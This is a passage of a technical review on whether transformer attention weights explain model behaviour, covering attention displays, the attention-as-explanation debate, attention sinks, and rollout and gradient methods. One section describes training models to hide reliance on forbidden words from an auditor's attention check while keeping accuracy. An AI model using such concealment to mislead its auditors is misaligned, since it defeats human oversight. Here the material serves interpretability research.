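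The sum is higher for the blood test, but the mean is more than twice as high for the advice about smoking. The sum shows how the head's attention is divided between the sentences, but it favours long ones. If all nine words had the same weight, the sums would be 0.78 for the blood test and 0.22 for the advice. The mean removes this advantage, but it hides the strong link to "normal" by averaging it with six words that receive little attention. The maximum uses only the highest weight in each sentence, so it preserves that link. It still favours long sentences somewhat, because they have more chances to contain a high weight.

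If the reply has several words, each has its own row of weights, and these rows need merging too. Clark and colleagues had the same problem with words that BERT splits into several tokens. They added up the weights to a word's tokens and averaged the weights from them, so the attention from each word still summed to 1. The same rule would work for sentences.

SAVIS scores a pair of sentences by the largest attention weight between their tokens in any layer or head, rather than by the sum or mean. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum to preserve strong signals from specialised heads. They worked with Gemma 7B, which has 448 heads. In that model, two 20-token sentences have 179,200 weights between them, and the display shows only the largest.

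One head with a fixed pattern can therefore determine many of the links shown. A head that always attends to the previous token links the start of each sentence to the end of the one before. If its weights are near 1, all neighbouring sentences get a score near 1, whatever they are about. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the model reasoned about a text and then rated it. The score between the last sentence of the reasoning and the rating that followed was 1.00, and they concluded that the reasoning had affected the rating. It may have, but a previous-token head would produce the same score. They also found stronger links between sentences when the model reasoned step by step, which they interpreted as more structured reasoning. To check whether such links reflect the content, researchers could shuffle the sentences and see which links remain.

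### SAVIS compared with other tools

Seo and colleagues first tried SAVIS with public relations professionals, who used Gemma to rate 100 public comments on a US environmental law. Gemma rated each comment 0 or 1 on four measures, such as trust. It gave one supportive comment a 0 for trust, and SAVIS showed an attention score of only 0.06 between that rating and the sentence expressing support. The professionals changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before rating, and its average accuracy rose from 77.5 to 94 percent. This technique is common, so they might have tried it without SAVIS.

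A comparison with 20 participants provides better evidence. They spent 60 minutes on the comments and 60 on 230 Amazon reviews, looking for mistakes in the model's ratings and revising the prompt to fix them. In each cell, the first number is for the comments and the second for the reviews. Accuracy is for the model's ratings after the revisions. Before the revisions, it was 77.5 percent for the comments and 82.5 percent for the reviews.

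| Tool | Errors found | Minutes to find an error | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.75 / 87.72 |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| No display | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.13 / 83.10 |

All the displays did far better than none at helping people find errors, and SAVIS was clearly faster than BertViz. Its lead over Dodrio was small, with a difference in final accuracy of about one text in each set. Seo and colleagues reported averages but not how much participants varied or how participants were assigned to the tools. If the same people used several tools on the same texts, they would already have known some of the errors.

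The comparison also had no group that saw made-up links between sentences, so people may have benefited only because the display drew their attention to particular sentences, as any highlighting would.

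## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

An attention display can help people find a model's mistakes even if the model did not rely on the highlighted words. In 2019, several groups tested whether models do rely on such words. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, like the classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of gender. Such a network reads a text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. It then computes a weight for each word, uses the weights to average the vectors, and makes a prediction from the average. Each text has only one set of weights, so researchers don't have to choose among heads and layers.

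Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and attending to different words should change the prediction.

### Comparing the weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of how much each word matters. Gradients measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, here with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out method measures how far the prediction moves when each word is deleted in turn. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of words the two rankings put in the same order. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

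The table gives average values for some of the tasks. Where there are two numbers, each is for one of the two classes the model chooses between.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review: positive or negative | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| Post: hockey or baseball | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
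| Hospital summary: diabetes or not | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For film reviews, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs. For the hockey and baseball posts, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. They agreed much better in the simpler network in the last column, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace concluded that the recurrent layer probably caused the poor agreement. By the time the network computes its weights, the vector for "waste" may contain information from anywhere in the review, but a heat map shows the weight as if it belonged to the word "waste" alone.

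Gradients and leave-one-out have flaws of their own, so low agreement doesn't prove that attention is at fault. Tau also counts every pair of words equally, so in a long text it depends mostly on the order of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge both points but reply that irrelevant words should lower agreement between any two measures, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on almost all the tasks.

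### Deleting the most-attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not test whether the weights rank the original words. In trained classifiers, they set chosen weights to 0, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings in film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Their main model first combines words into sentence vectors and then uses attention to combine the sentences, so each weight they tested in it applied to a whole sentence.

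Deleting the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than deleting a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But in 84.2 to 89.6 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the predicted class. In just 7.6 to 12.2 percent, deleting the highest-weighted sentence changed the class but deleting the random one didn't.

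Part of the reason is redundancy. If four sentences in a question are about football, the classifier can still output "sports" without any one of them. A deletion that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the deleted sentence. Serrano and Smith addressed this by deleting items one after another until the class changed, and comparing different orders of deletion. Redundancy affects every order, so an order that needs fewer deletions is a better guide to what the decision depends on.

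Deleting by attention weight usually worked faster than deleting at random, but deleting by gradient worked faster still. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, deleting by gradient was the faster of the two on at least 1.6 times as many texts as deleting by attention. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations had shown the same pattern, although the two groups used different models and methods. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which fits it doing better than random deletion but worse than gradients.

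### Swapping in different weights

Jain and Wallace tested their other property by replacing a trained model's attention weights. In one example, the model gave a film review a 1 percent probability of being positive, with the highest weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was", and the probability stayed at 1 percent. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

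They repeated this on all their datasets. One version shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. Another searched for the weights that differed most from the originals without changing the predicted probability by more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for weights that fall on entirely different words. Many texts had alternative weights that scored close to 0.69. Texts about patients whom the model had judged diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, are enough to determine the prediction.

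In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the swaps. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce them. It's also unsurprising that different weights can give the same output. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single number. The new weights have to satisfy only two equations, one to keep that number the same and one to make the weights add up to 1, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them.

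Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by giving every word the same weight and training the rest of the network as usual. On the news and sports tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, fell by less than 0.01. It fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on long film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the news and sports tasks because, when equal weights do nearly as well, finding that swapped weights don't change the prediction means little. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. For texts that the model judged not to show diabetes, the weights varied so much between these ordinary runs that the extreme alternatives looked less remarkable.

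Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete adversaries, each a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's predictions while its attention differs as much as possible. For long film reviews, one adversary's weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.905, within 0.003 of the original's. For diabetes, a difference of about 0.41 did not lower the score, but at 0.646 the score fell to 0.690, below that of the network with equal weights. At least for film reviews, then, their own rebuttal produced a working model with very different attention and nearly the same predictions. They concede that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though less so than Jain and Wallace's swaps suggest.

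Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from using the weights in another network. They trained a small network that processes each word separately and then combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
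| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on film reviews, but not on either medical task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures real information about which words matter for the task.

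That conclusion is fair, but it is about the task rather than the model. The small network can benefit only from weights on words that are informative by themselves. An adversary may have moved the evidence from "waste" into the vector for "was" before attending to that vector. Its weight on "was" would then correctly show where the prediction came from, but would not help a network that receives only the word "was".

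Adversaries may also be unusually easy to train for classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an attempt to train them for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention on either task. The survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes related work that found that weights track importance only when they are essential to the model's prediction.

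### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary of this kind is free to attend anywhere except where the original did. Pruthi and colleagues had a more practical worry, that a developer could hide a model's reliance on particular words from an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

Here *m* is the attention mass on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when these words receive no attention and 0.69λ when they receive half of it, and it grows without limit as *m* approaches 1. The rest of the training objective still rewards correct predictions, so the network learns to use the words while barely attending to them.

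The classifier that told physicians from surgeons was recurrent, but the method also worked on BERT, which is a transformer. In one task, each text consisted of a film review and an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and BERT had to say whether the review was positive. Without the review, its accuracy was 50.4 percent, which is about chance. Pruthi and colleagues penalised whichever attention head attended most to the review. The largest share of attention that any head gave the review, measured from the token used for classification, fell from 96.2 percent to below 0.01 percent, but accuracy only fell from 90.8 to 90.7 percent. An auditor who checked those weights head by head would have wrongly concluded that the model was ignoring the review.

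Hiding sometimes makes a model perform worse. A recurrent network's accuracy on the same task fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty reduced attention to the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent and barely hurt the translations. A stronger penalty reduced this attention to 1.1 percent but lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 20.6, which was still better than the 18.5 of a network with equal attention weights.

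Recurrent networks got around the penalty on attention to forbidden words by passing information from those words to others before the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues found that a network that couldn't do this made the forbidden words' vectors longer instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector, so a display that shows only the weights understates how much those words contribute.

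### Why different weights can give the same output

These experiments found alternative weights by searching or training. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such weights must exist for a transformer's attention head whenever the text is long enough. To see why, suppose a head is processing the last token of "Paris is lovely today", and each value vector has two entries. All the numbers in this example are invented.

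| Token | Value | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| is | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| lovely | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| today | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Output | | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |

A display would show "Paris" as the most important word with weights A and "lovely" with weights B. Weights B are 0.2 lower on each of the first two tokens and 0.2 higher on each of the last two, but the output is the same because the values of "Paris" and "is" add up to the same vector as those of "lovely" and "today".

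In a longer text, such cancellations are unavoidable. Take a head whose values have 64 entries, as in the smaller BERT, and a token that attends to 200 tokens. Write its weights as a row *a* of 200 numbers, and the values as a table *V* with 200 rows and 64 columns. The blend of values is then *aV*, a row of 64 numbers. Adding a row of changes *d* to the weights leaves the blend as it was, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

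$$dV=0\quad\text{and}\quad d_1+d_2+\dots+d_{200}=0$$

The left-hand condition gives 64 linear equations, one for each column of *V*, and the right-hand one adds another. With 65 equations for 200 unknowns, there are always at least 200 − 65 = 135 independent solutions. The new weights must also not be negative, but the softmax makes every original weight greater than 0, so any solution meets this condition if it is scaled down far enough. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce exactly the same output, and everything the model computes afterwards is the same too.

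Weights on 200 tokens can change in 199 independent ways without altering their sum, and at least 135 of these have no effect on the head's output. An edit made by hand will usually still change the output, because it will combine changes that have an effect with changes that don't. If one token has nearly all the weight, there is little room for other weights that give the same output, because the remaining weights are too close to 0 to be reduced by much. The argument doesn't apply to short texts. In a model that hides later tokens, it applies from the 66th token onward if the values have 64 entries, or from the 130th if they have 128.

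In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the head might be unable to produce the alternative weights, even though they add up correctly. For 200 tokens, it computes 40,000 scores from 200 queries and 200 keys of 64 entries each. That is only 25,600 numbers, so it can't produce every possible table of scores. The researchers conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues implied, but still not reliably unique.

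Even without this correction, a display of attention weights is still accurate, because it shows the particular set of weights the model computed. But the proof rules out concluding that "Paris" mattered more for the output than "lovely" because its weight was twice as large.

### From classifiers to models that write text

Brunner's proof applies to current language models because it depends only on how an attention head works. Most of the other results are less certain to apply. The correlations and deletion counts come from small networks with one or two attention layers, most of which sorted texts into ten classes or fewer, and the numbers would probably differ in a model with thousands of heads. Serrano and Smith warn that their deletion test wouldn't work on a language model without changes. Such a model chooses among so many possible next tokens that almost any deletion could change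 its choice.

But transformer layers also mix information between tokens, which is why attention did badly in recurrent networks. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT and found that a token's own contribution to its vector shrinks from layer to layer, although it usually remains the largest single contribution. Transformers also have many attention heads, unlike recurrent classifiers. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) mentions that preliminary tests on models like BERT gave little hope of finding a single layer or head whose weights people would find convincing.

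In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted parts of the prompts given to text-generating models and measured how much less likely each model became to produce its original answer. In several cases, attention averaged over all heads and layers predicted these effects quite inaccurately. Averaging can hide the heads that are informative. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked about the field goals in a football match and listed their distances, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to exactly those three numbers in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to passages with no obvious connection to the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used deletions to learn how much to rely on each head, the combined weights predicted the effects well. The attention weights of a text-generating model therefore contain usable information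 about what it relies on, but people need some method besides looking at the weights, such as deletion tests, to find out which heads carry it.

Deletion tests can themselves be unfair. Some keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score and check how well the model still does. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and looks better for that reason alone. A row of attention weights sums to 1, so without rescaling it would keep one word on average, however long the text. Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same amount. They also separate two questions that earlier studies had often mixed. After removing a word, researchers can let the model compute new attention weights, which shows what the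 model would do without the word, or keep the old weights, which shows how much the word's content contributed through them. An attention weight can be a fair guide to only one of these.

### Raising attention on function words

If attention to certain tokens makes a model work well, increasing it should help. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. They hypothesized that these tokens relay information across a clause. They added a fixed number, at most 2, to the score of every function token before the softmax, in every head and layer. At the highest setting, average attention to function tokens five places back rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta, and by 24 percent in the smallest Llama 3.2.

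| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant gain |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant gain |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Small gains at short distances, small losses at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse, by up to 5 percentage points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not cause it. They argue that function tokens help because of the information in their vectors, and that extra attention to these vectors provides no further benefit.

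The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Two random seeds per Llama model are too few, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge for the negative result, and all four models are tiny by current standards. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The rise was also modest. In a head that gave function tokens 10 percent of its attention, adding 2 to their scores would increase their share to 45 percent. The outcome measure is also unclear. They report changes in "degradation", which they define as the loss of attention with distance, and they describe no separate measure of the model's predictions for this experiment.

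Most importantly, they applied the same bias to all heads. Heads have different functions, so extra attention to commas may help one and disrupt another. The experiment is evidence against raising attention everywhere, but other researchers have steered models successfully by choosing the heads or the tokens more carefully.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name first. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5 percent. They measured that attention had fallen by 82 percent in OPT and 90 percent in Llama at that distance. The model that kept more attention therefore retrieved more facts, although they present the result as the opposite of what one would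 expect from attention. Their view is better supported by the finding that both models did better as the fact moved further away, although attention to it presumably fell. This evidence is also uncertain, because moving the fact changed the spacing between it and the others.

### What each side was arguing about

Some of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish several meanings. An explanation can be insight into one part of the mechanism, which attention weights provide by definition because they are the proportions in which a head blends its values. It can also be a plausible story about the decision, which only people can judge. Jain and Wallace wanted, and tested for, a faithful account of which words were responsible for the whole model's output.

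By that standard, the critics are right about recurrent classifiers, where a high weight is only weak evidence that a word mattered and gradients are usually a better guide. Pruthi and colleagues establish that a low weight doesn't prove the model ignored a word. This claim is narrower but better supported, and it also holds for transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter establish that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary weights, since another network can benefit from them. They also show that swapping weights into a finished model is a poor test of how the model normally works. These results are all consistent with one another.

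Researchers still disagree over whether an explanation has to be the only one. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", either word may be enough for a negative verdict, and a model could attend to one or the other. Jain and Wallace think a good explanation should then highlight both. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second one doesn't discredit the first.

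Who is right depends on what the reader needs. The word "waste" is enough for an editor who wants to see some of the evidence for a verdict. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender can't rely on attention weights, because the model might attend to an applicant's degree and still take gender into account. The auditor would learn more by changing the gender words in the applications and checking whether the model's decisions change.

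## What do raw attention weights leave out, and can it be recovered?

An attention weight doesn't show how large the attended token's value vector is, which words the information in that vector first came from, or why the query matched the key. Anyone who can run the model can recover some of this from its other internal numbers.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

Attention sinks are the clearest case in which a large weight contributes little. As in GPT-2, most of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. That token gets almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). In Llama, it is a marker that the software puts before every text, so it carries no information about what the user wrote. Barbero and colleagues also found that the marker received an average weight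 of at least 0.8 in 46 percent of the heads in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, 73 percent in the 70B version and 78 percent in the 405B version.

The cause is the softmax, which makes each head distribute a fixed total of attention (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). The weights add up to 1 even if nothing in view matches the query, so to add almost nothing to the residual stream, a head has to attend to a token with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that does this. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector in the text, and the first token had the shortest. A heat map of this head would show high weight on the first token exactly where the head adds almost nothing.

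The mask makes the first token suitable for this role. Every later token can attend to it, but it can't receive information from any other (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). Its vector is therefore the same in every text that opens with the same marker. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in models such as Llama and Qwen. Early in the model, usually in a feed-forward network, a few entries of the token's vector become enormous. Before each later attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which shrinks the token's other entries to almost zero. The rescaled vector hardly varies, so neither does the token's key, and heads can learn queries that reliably match it. Other layers near the end of the model cancel the enormous entries.

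Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep information from mixing too much. Each layer blends the tokens' vectors, which could become too similar to tell apart after many layers. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had also removed the opening marker. They also found that small models trained on 128-token passages developed almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer passages developed many.

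But models can do without sinks. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the model's design and training, and the models predicted text as well as before. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, 2025) multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. Their standard model gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. With the gate, these shares fell to 4.8 and 4 percent, and the models did better on most benchmarks. A gate near 0 switches a head off directly. Models probably need some way to do this, and ordinary transformers use a sink because they have no gate.

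Heat maps of gated models look cleaner, but the gate is one more factor that the weights don't show. A word could have a weight of 0.9 and contribute nothing because the gate is at 0. Removing the sink from a display isn't always safe. An analysis reviewed in *BOS Summary* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, the sink holds information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. It is better to measure what a sink contributes than to assume it contributes nothing.

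### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed such a measure. A head's output for token *i* is a sum over all the tokens *j* in view:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

A raw attention weight α leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. This vector, *f*(*x*), is the token's vector after the head has applied its value and output matrices. Displaying ‖α*f*(*x*)‖ instead of α alone accounts for both, because it shows the length of the vector each token adds.

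| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Paris | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

By weight, the marker looks three times as important as "Paris", but "Paris" adds almost seven times as much to the output.

Clark and colleagues noticed that many BERT heads attend heavily to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. They suspected that this attention had little effect. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed it on the same 992 Wikipedia extracts. The separator had large weights but added little, because its vectors were short where its weights were high (a rank correlation of −0.69). Full stops and commas showed the same pattern more weakly. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are less misleading. Even so, vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 percent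 around their mean, which is enough to reverse the order of two words with similar weights. BERT's vectors are also shorter for common words than for rare ones, while its weights barely depend on word frequency.

They then repeated the word-alignment test on a transformer that translates German into English. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 percent with weights alone and 25.0 percent with weights multiplied by vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

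These results depend on which row of weights is matched to each English word. A translation model writes a word, then takes that word as input to predict the next one. The error rates above use the weights from the step that takes the word as input. With the weights from the step that produced the word, the rates were 47.7 and 41.4 percent. Labelling the rows with the wrong word raised the error rates far more than leaving out the lengths did. Koehn and Knowles had found a similar one-word offset in their German-to-English weights, though in a recurrent network.

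The method takes little extra compute, because the model already computes most of what it needs. But a vector's length doesn't capture its direction. If one token adds (2, 0) and another adds (−2, 0), both vectors have a length of 2, but they cancel out. A short vector can also matter more than a long one if later layers respond to its direction.

### Tracing attention back to the words

The labels on a heat map are also less accurate in later layers, where each position's vector contains information from other words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the original words.

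Both methods first have to account for the residual stream, in which attention adds to each token's vector instead of replacing it. If *V* is the table of the tokens' vectors and *W* the table of attention weights, averaged over the heads of a layer, this gives

$$V_{\text{new}}=V+WV=(W+I)V$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Dividing by 2 makes each row add up to 1 again:

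$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these tables layer by layer, starting from the first:

$$R_1=A_1,\qquad R_l=A_l\,R_{l-1}$$

Take "Paris is lovely" and a masked model with two layers. In the first layer, suppose that "is" gives "Paris" 0.8 and itself 0.2, and that "lovely" gives the three words 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After the adjustment for the residual stream, the first layer's table is:

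| From | Paris | is | lovely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| lovely | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the second layer, "lovely" gives the three positions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which the adjustment turns into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. To find how much of "Paris" reaches "lovely", multiply the numbers along each path and add the results:

$$0.05\times1.0+0.40\times0.4+0.55\times0.1=0.265$$

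The largest part, 0.16, comes through "is", which picked up information from "Paris" in the first layer. The same calculation gives 0.405 for "is" and 0.33 for "lovely". In the second layer's raw weights, "is" scores eight times as high as "Paris", but in the rollout it scores only about one and a half times as high.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. For each input word, it looks for the largest flow *f* that can run from the final position *s* to that word *t*:

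$$\max\sum_v f_{sv}\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le f_{uv}\le A_{uv}\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_u f_{uv}=\sum_w f_{vw}\ \text{ for } v\neq s,t$$

No pipe can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters a position between the two ends must also leave it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From "lovely" to "Paris", the three paths carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.55 in total. The word "is" has a total of 0.70. These totals don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each flow as if the others didn't exist.

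Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer without a mask that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between these effects and each attention measure.

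| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are both much better than raw weights from the last layer. But raw weights from the first layer do about as well as either, perhaps because each position there still holds only its own word. On DistilBERT, tested with sentiment analysis, none of the three correlated well with gradients. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

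The weak results are understandable because both methods assume that half of each vector comes from the residual stream and half from attention, that all heads count equally, and that a weight measures how much information moves. They also leave out the lengths of the vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do, and they can't represent one contribution cancelling another.

Masked models cause a further problem because the first token can attend only to itself. Any share that rollout assigns to it in one layer therefore stays there in all the earlier layers. If every other token gives the first token 0.8 of its attention, as in the largest Llama 3.1, each layer moves 0.4 of the remaining share to it. After ten layers, only 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6 percent, is left for all the other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in masked models and recommended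 correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to, but that correction alone would not remove a strong sink.

Flow is also slow. They estimate that doubling the length of a text makes rollout take about 4 times as much computation and flow about 16 times as much. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. It also criticised the evaluation because every BERT comparison relied on scores from the same network, rather than on an independent record of which words mattered.

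### Combining attention with gradients

Rollout gives the same result whichever output a person asks about. If a film review contains both "brilliant" and "boring", rollout can't show which word supports a positive verdict. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* therefore combines attention with gradients, which depend on the chosen output, and removes contributions that count against that output.

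A simpler version of this idea appears in Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. For every attention weight, they compute how much the score for a chosen class would rise if the weight rose slightly. They then multiply each weight by this gradient and average over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{lh}\circ\max(G^{lh},0)$$

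The circle means multiplying entry by entry, and the maximum sets negative gradients to 0. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1 counts for 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 counts for 0.4. The gradient reflects all the computation between the head and the output, unlike the length of a vector.

They used three BERT classifiers to test several ways of turning these numbers into one score per word. The best way used only the links from the token BERT uses for classification. To check the scores, they masked the highest-scoring words, up to half of the text, and measured how far the model's output for its original class fell. A larger fall means better scores. SHAP, the last method in the table, masks many combinations of words and runs the model on each.

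| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention, averaged | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Averaged attention is clearly better than chance, and adding gradients improves it enough to compete with SHAP. When Eggen and colleagues instead kept only the most important words and masked the rest, SHAP did better on long reviews and news. Attention with gradients takes much less computation than SHAP, since it needs only one run of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients. But it can't show which words counted against the model's output, because it discards negative gradients. A gradient also predicts only the effect of a slight change in a weight, and removing a word is a large change.

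### What a head matches and what it copies

These methods better measure how much a word contributes, but they don't show what it contributes. Anthropic's tool HeadVis addresses this by analysing where a head attends separately from what it passes on, a distinction that Elhage and colleagues drew. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies the tool to Claude Haiku 3.5.

HeadVis describes a token's vector as a combination of features. These are directions in the model's internal vectors which a separate network has identified and which people can often label, such as "the current token is a line break". Suppose that the vector of the attending token contains features *u<sub>i</sub>* in amounts *a<sub>i</sub>*, and that of the attended token contains features *w<sub>j</sub>* in amounts *b<sub>j</sub>*. Leaving out the adjustment for word position, the attention score is then approximately

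$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\,(u_iW_Q)\cdot(w_jW_K)$$

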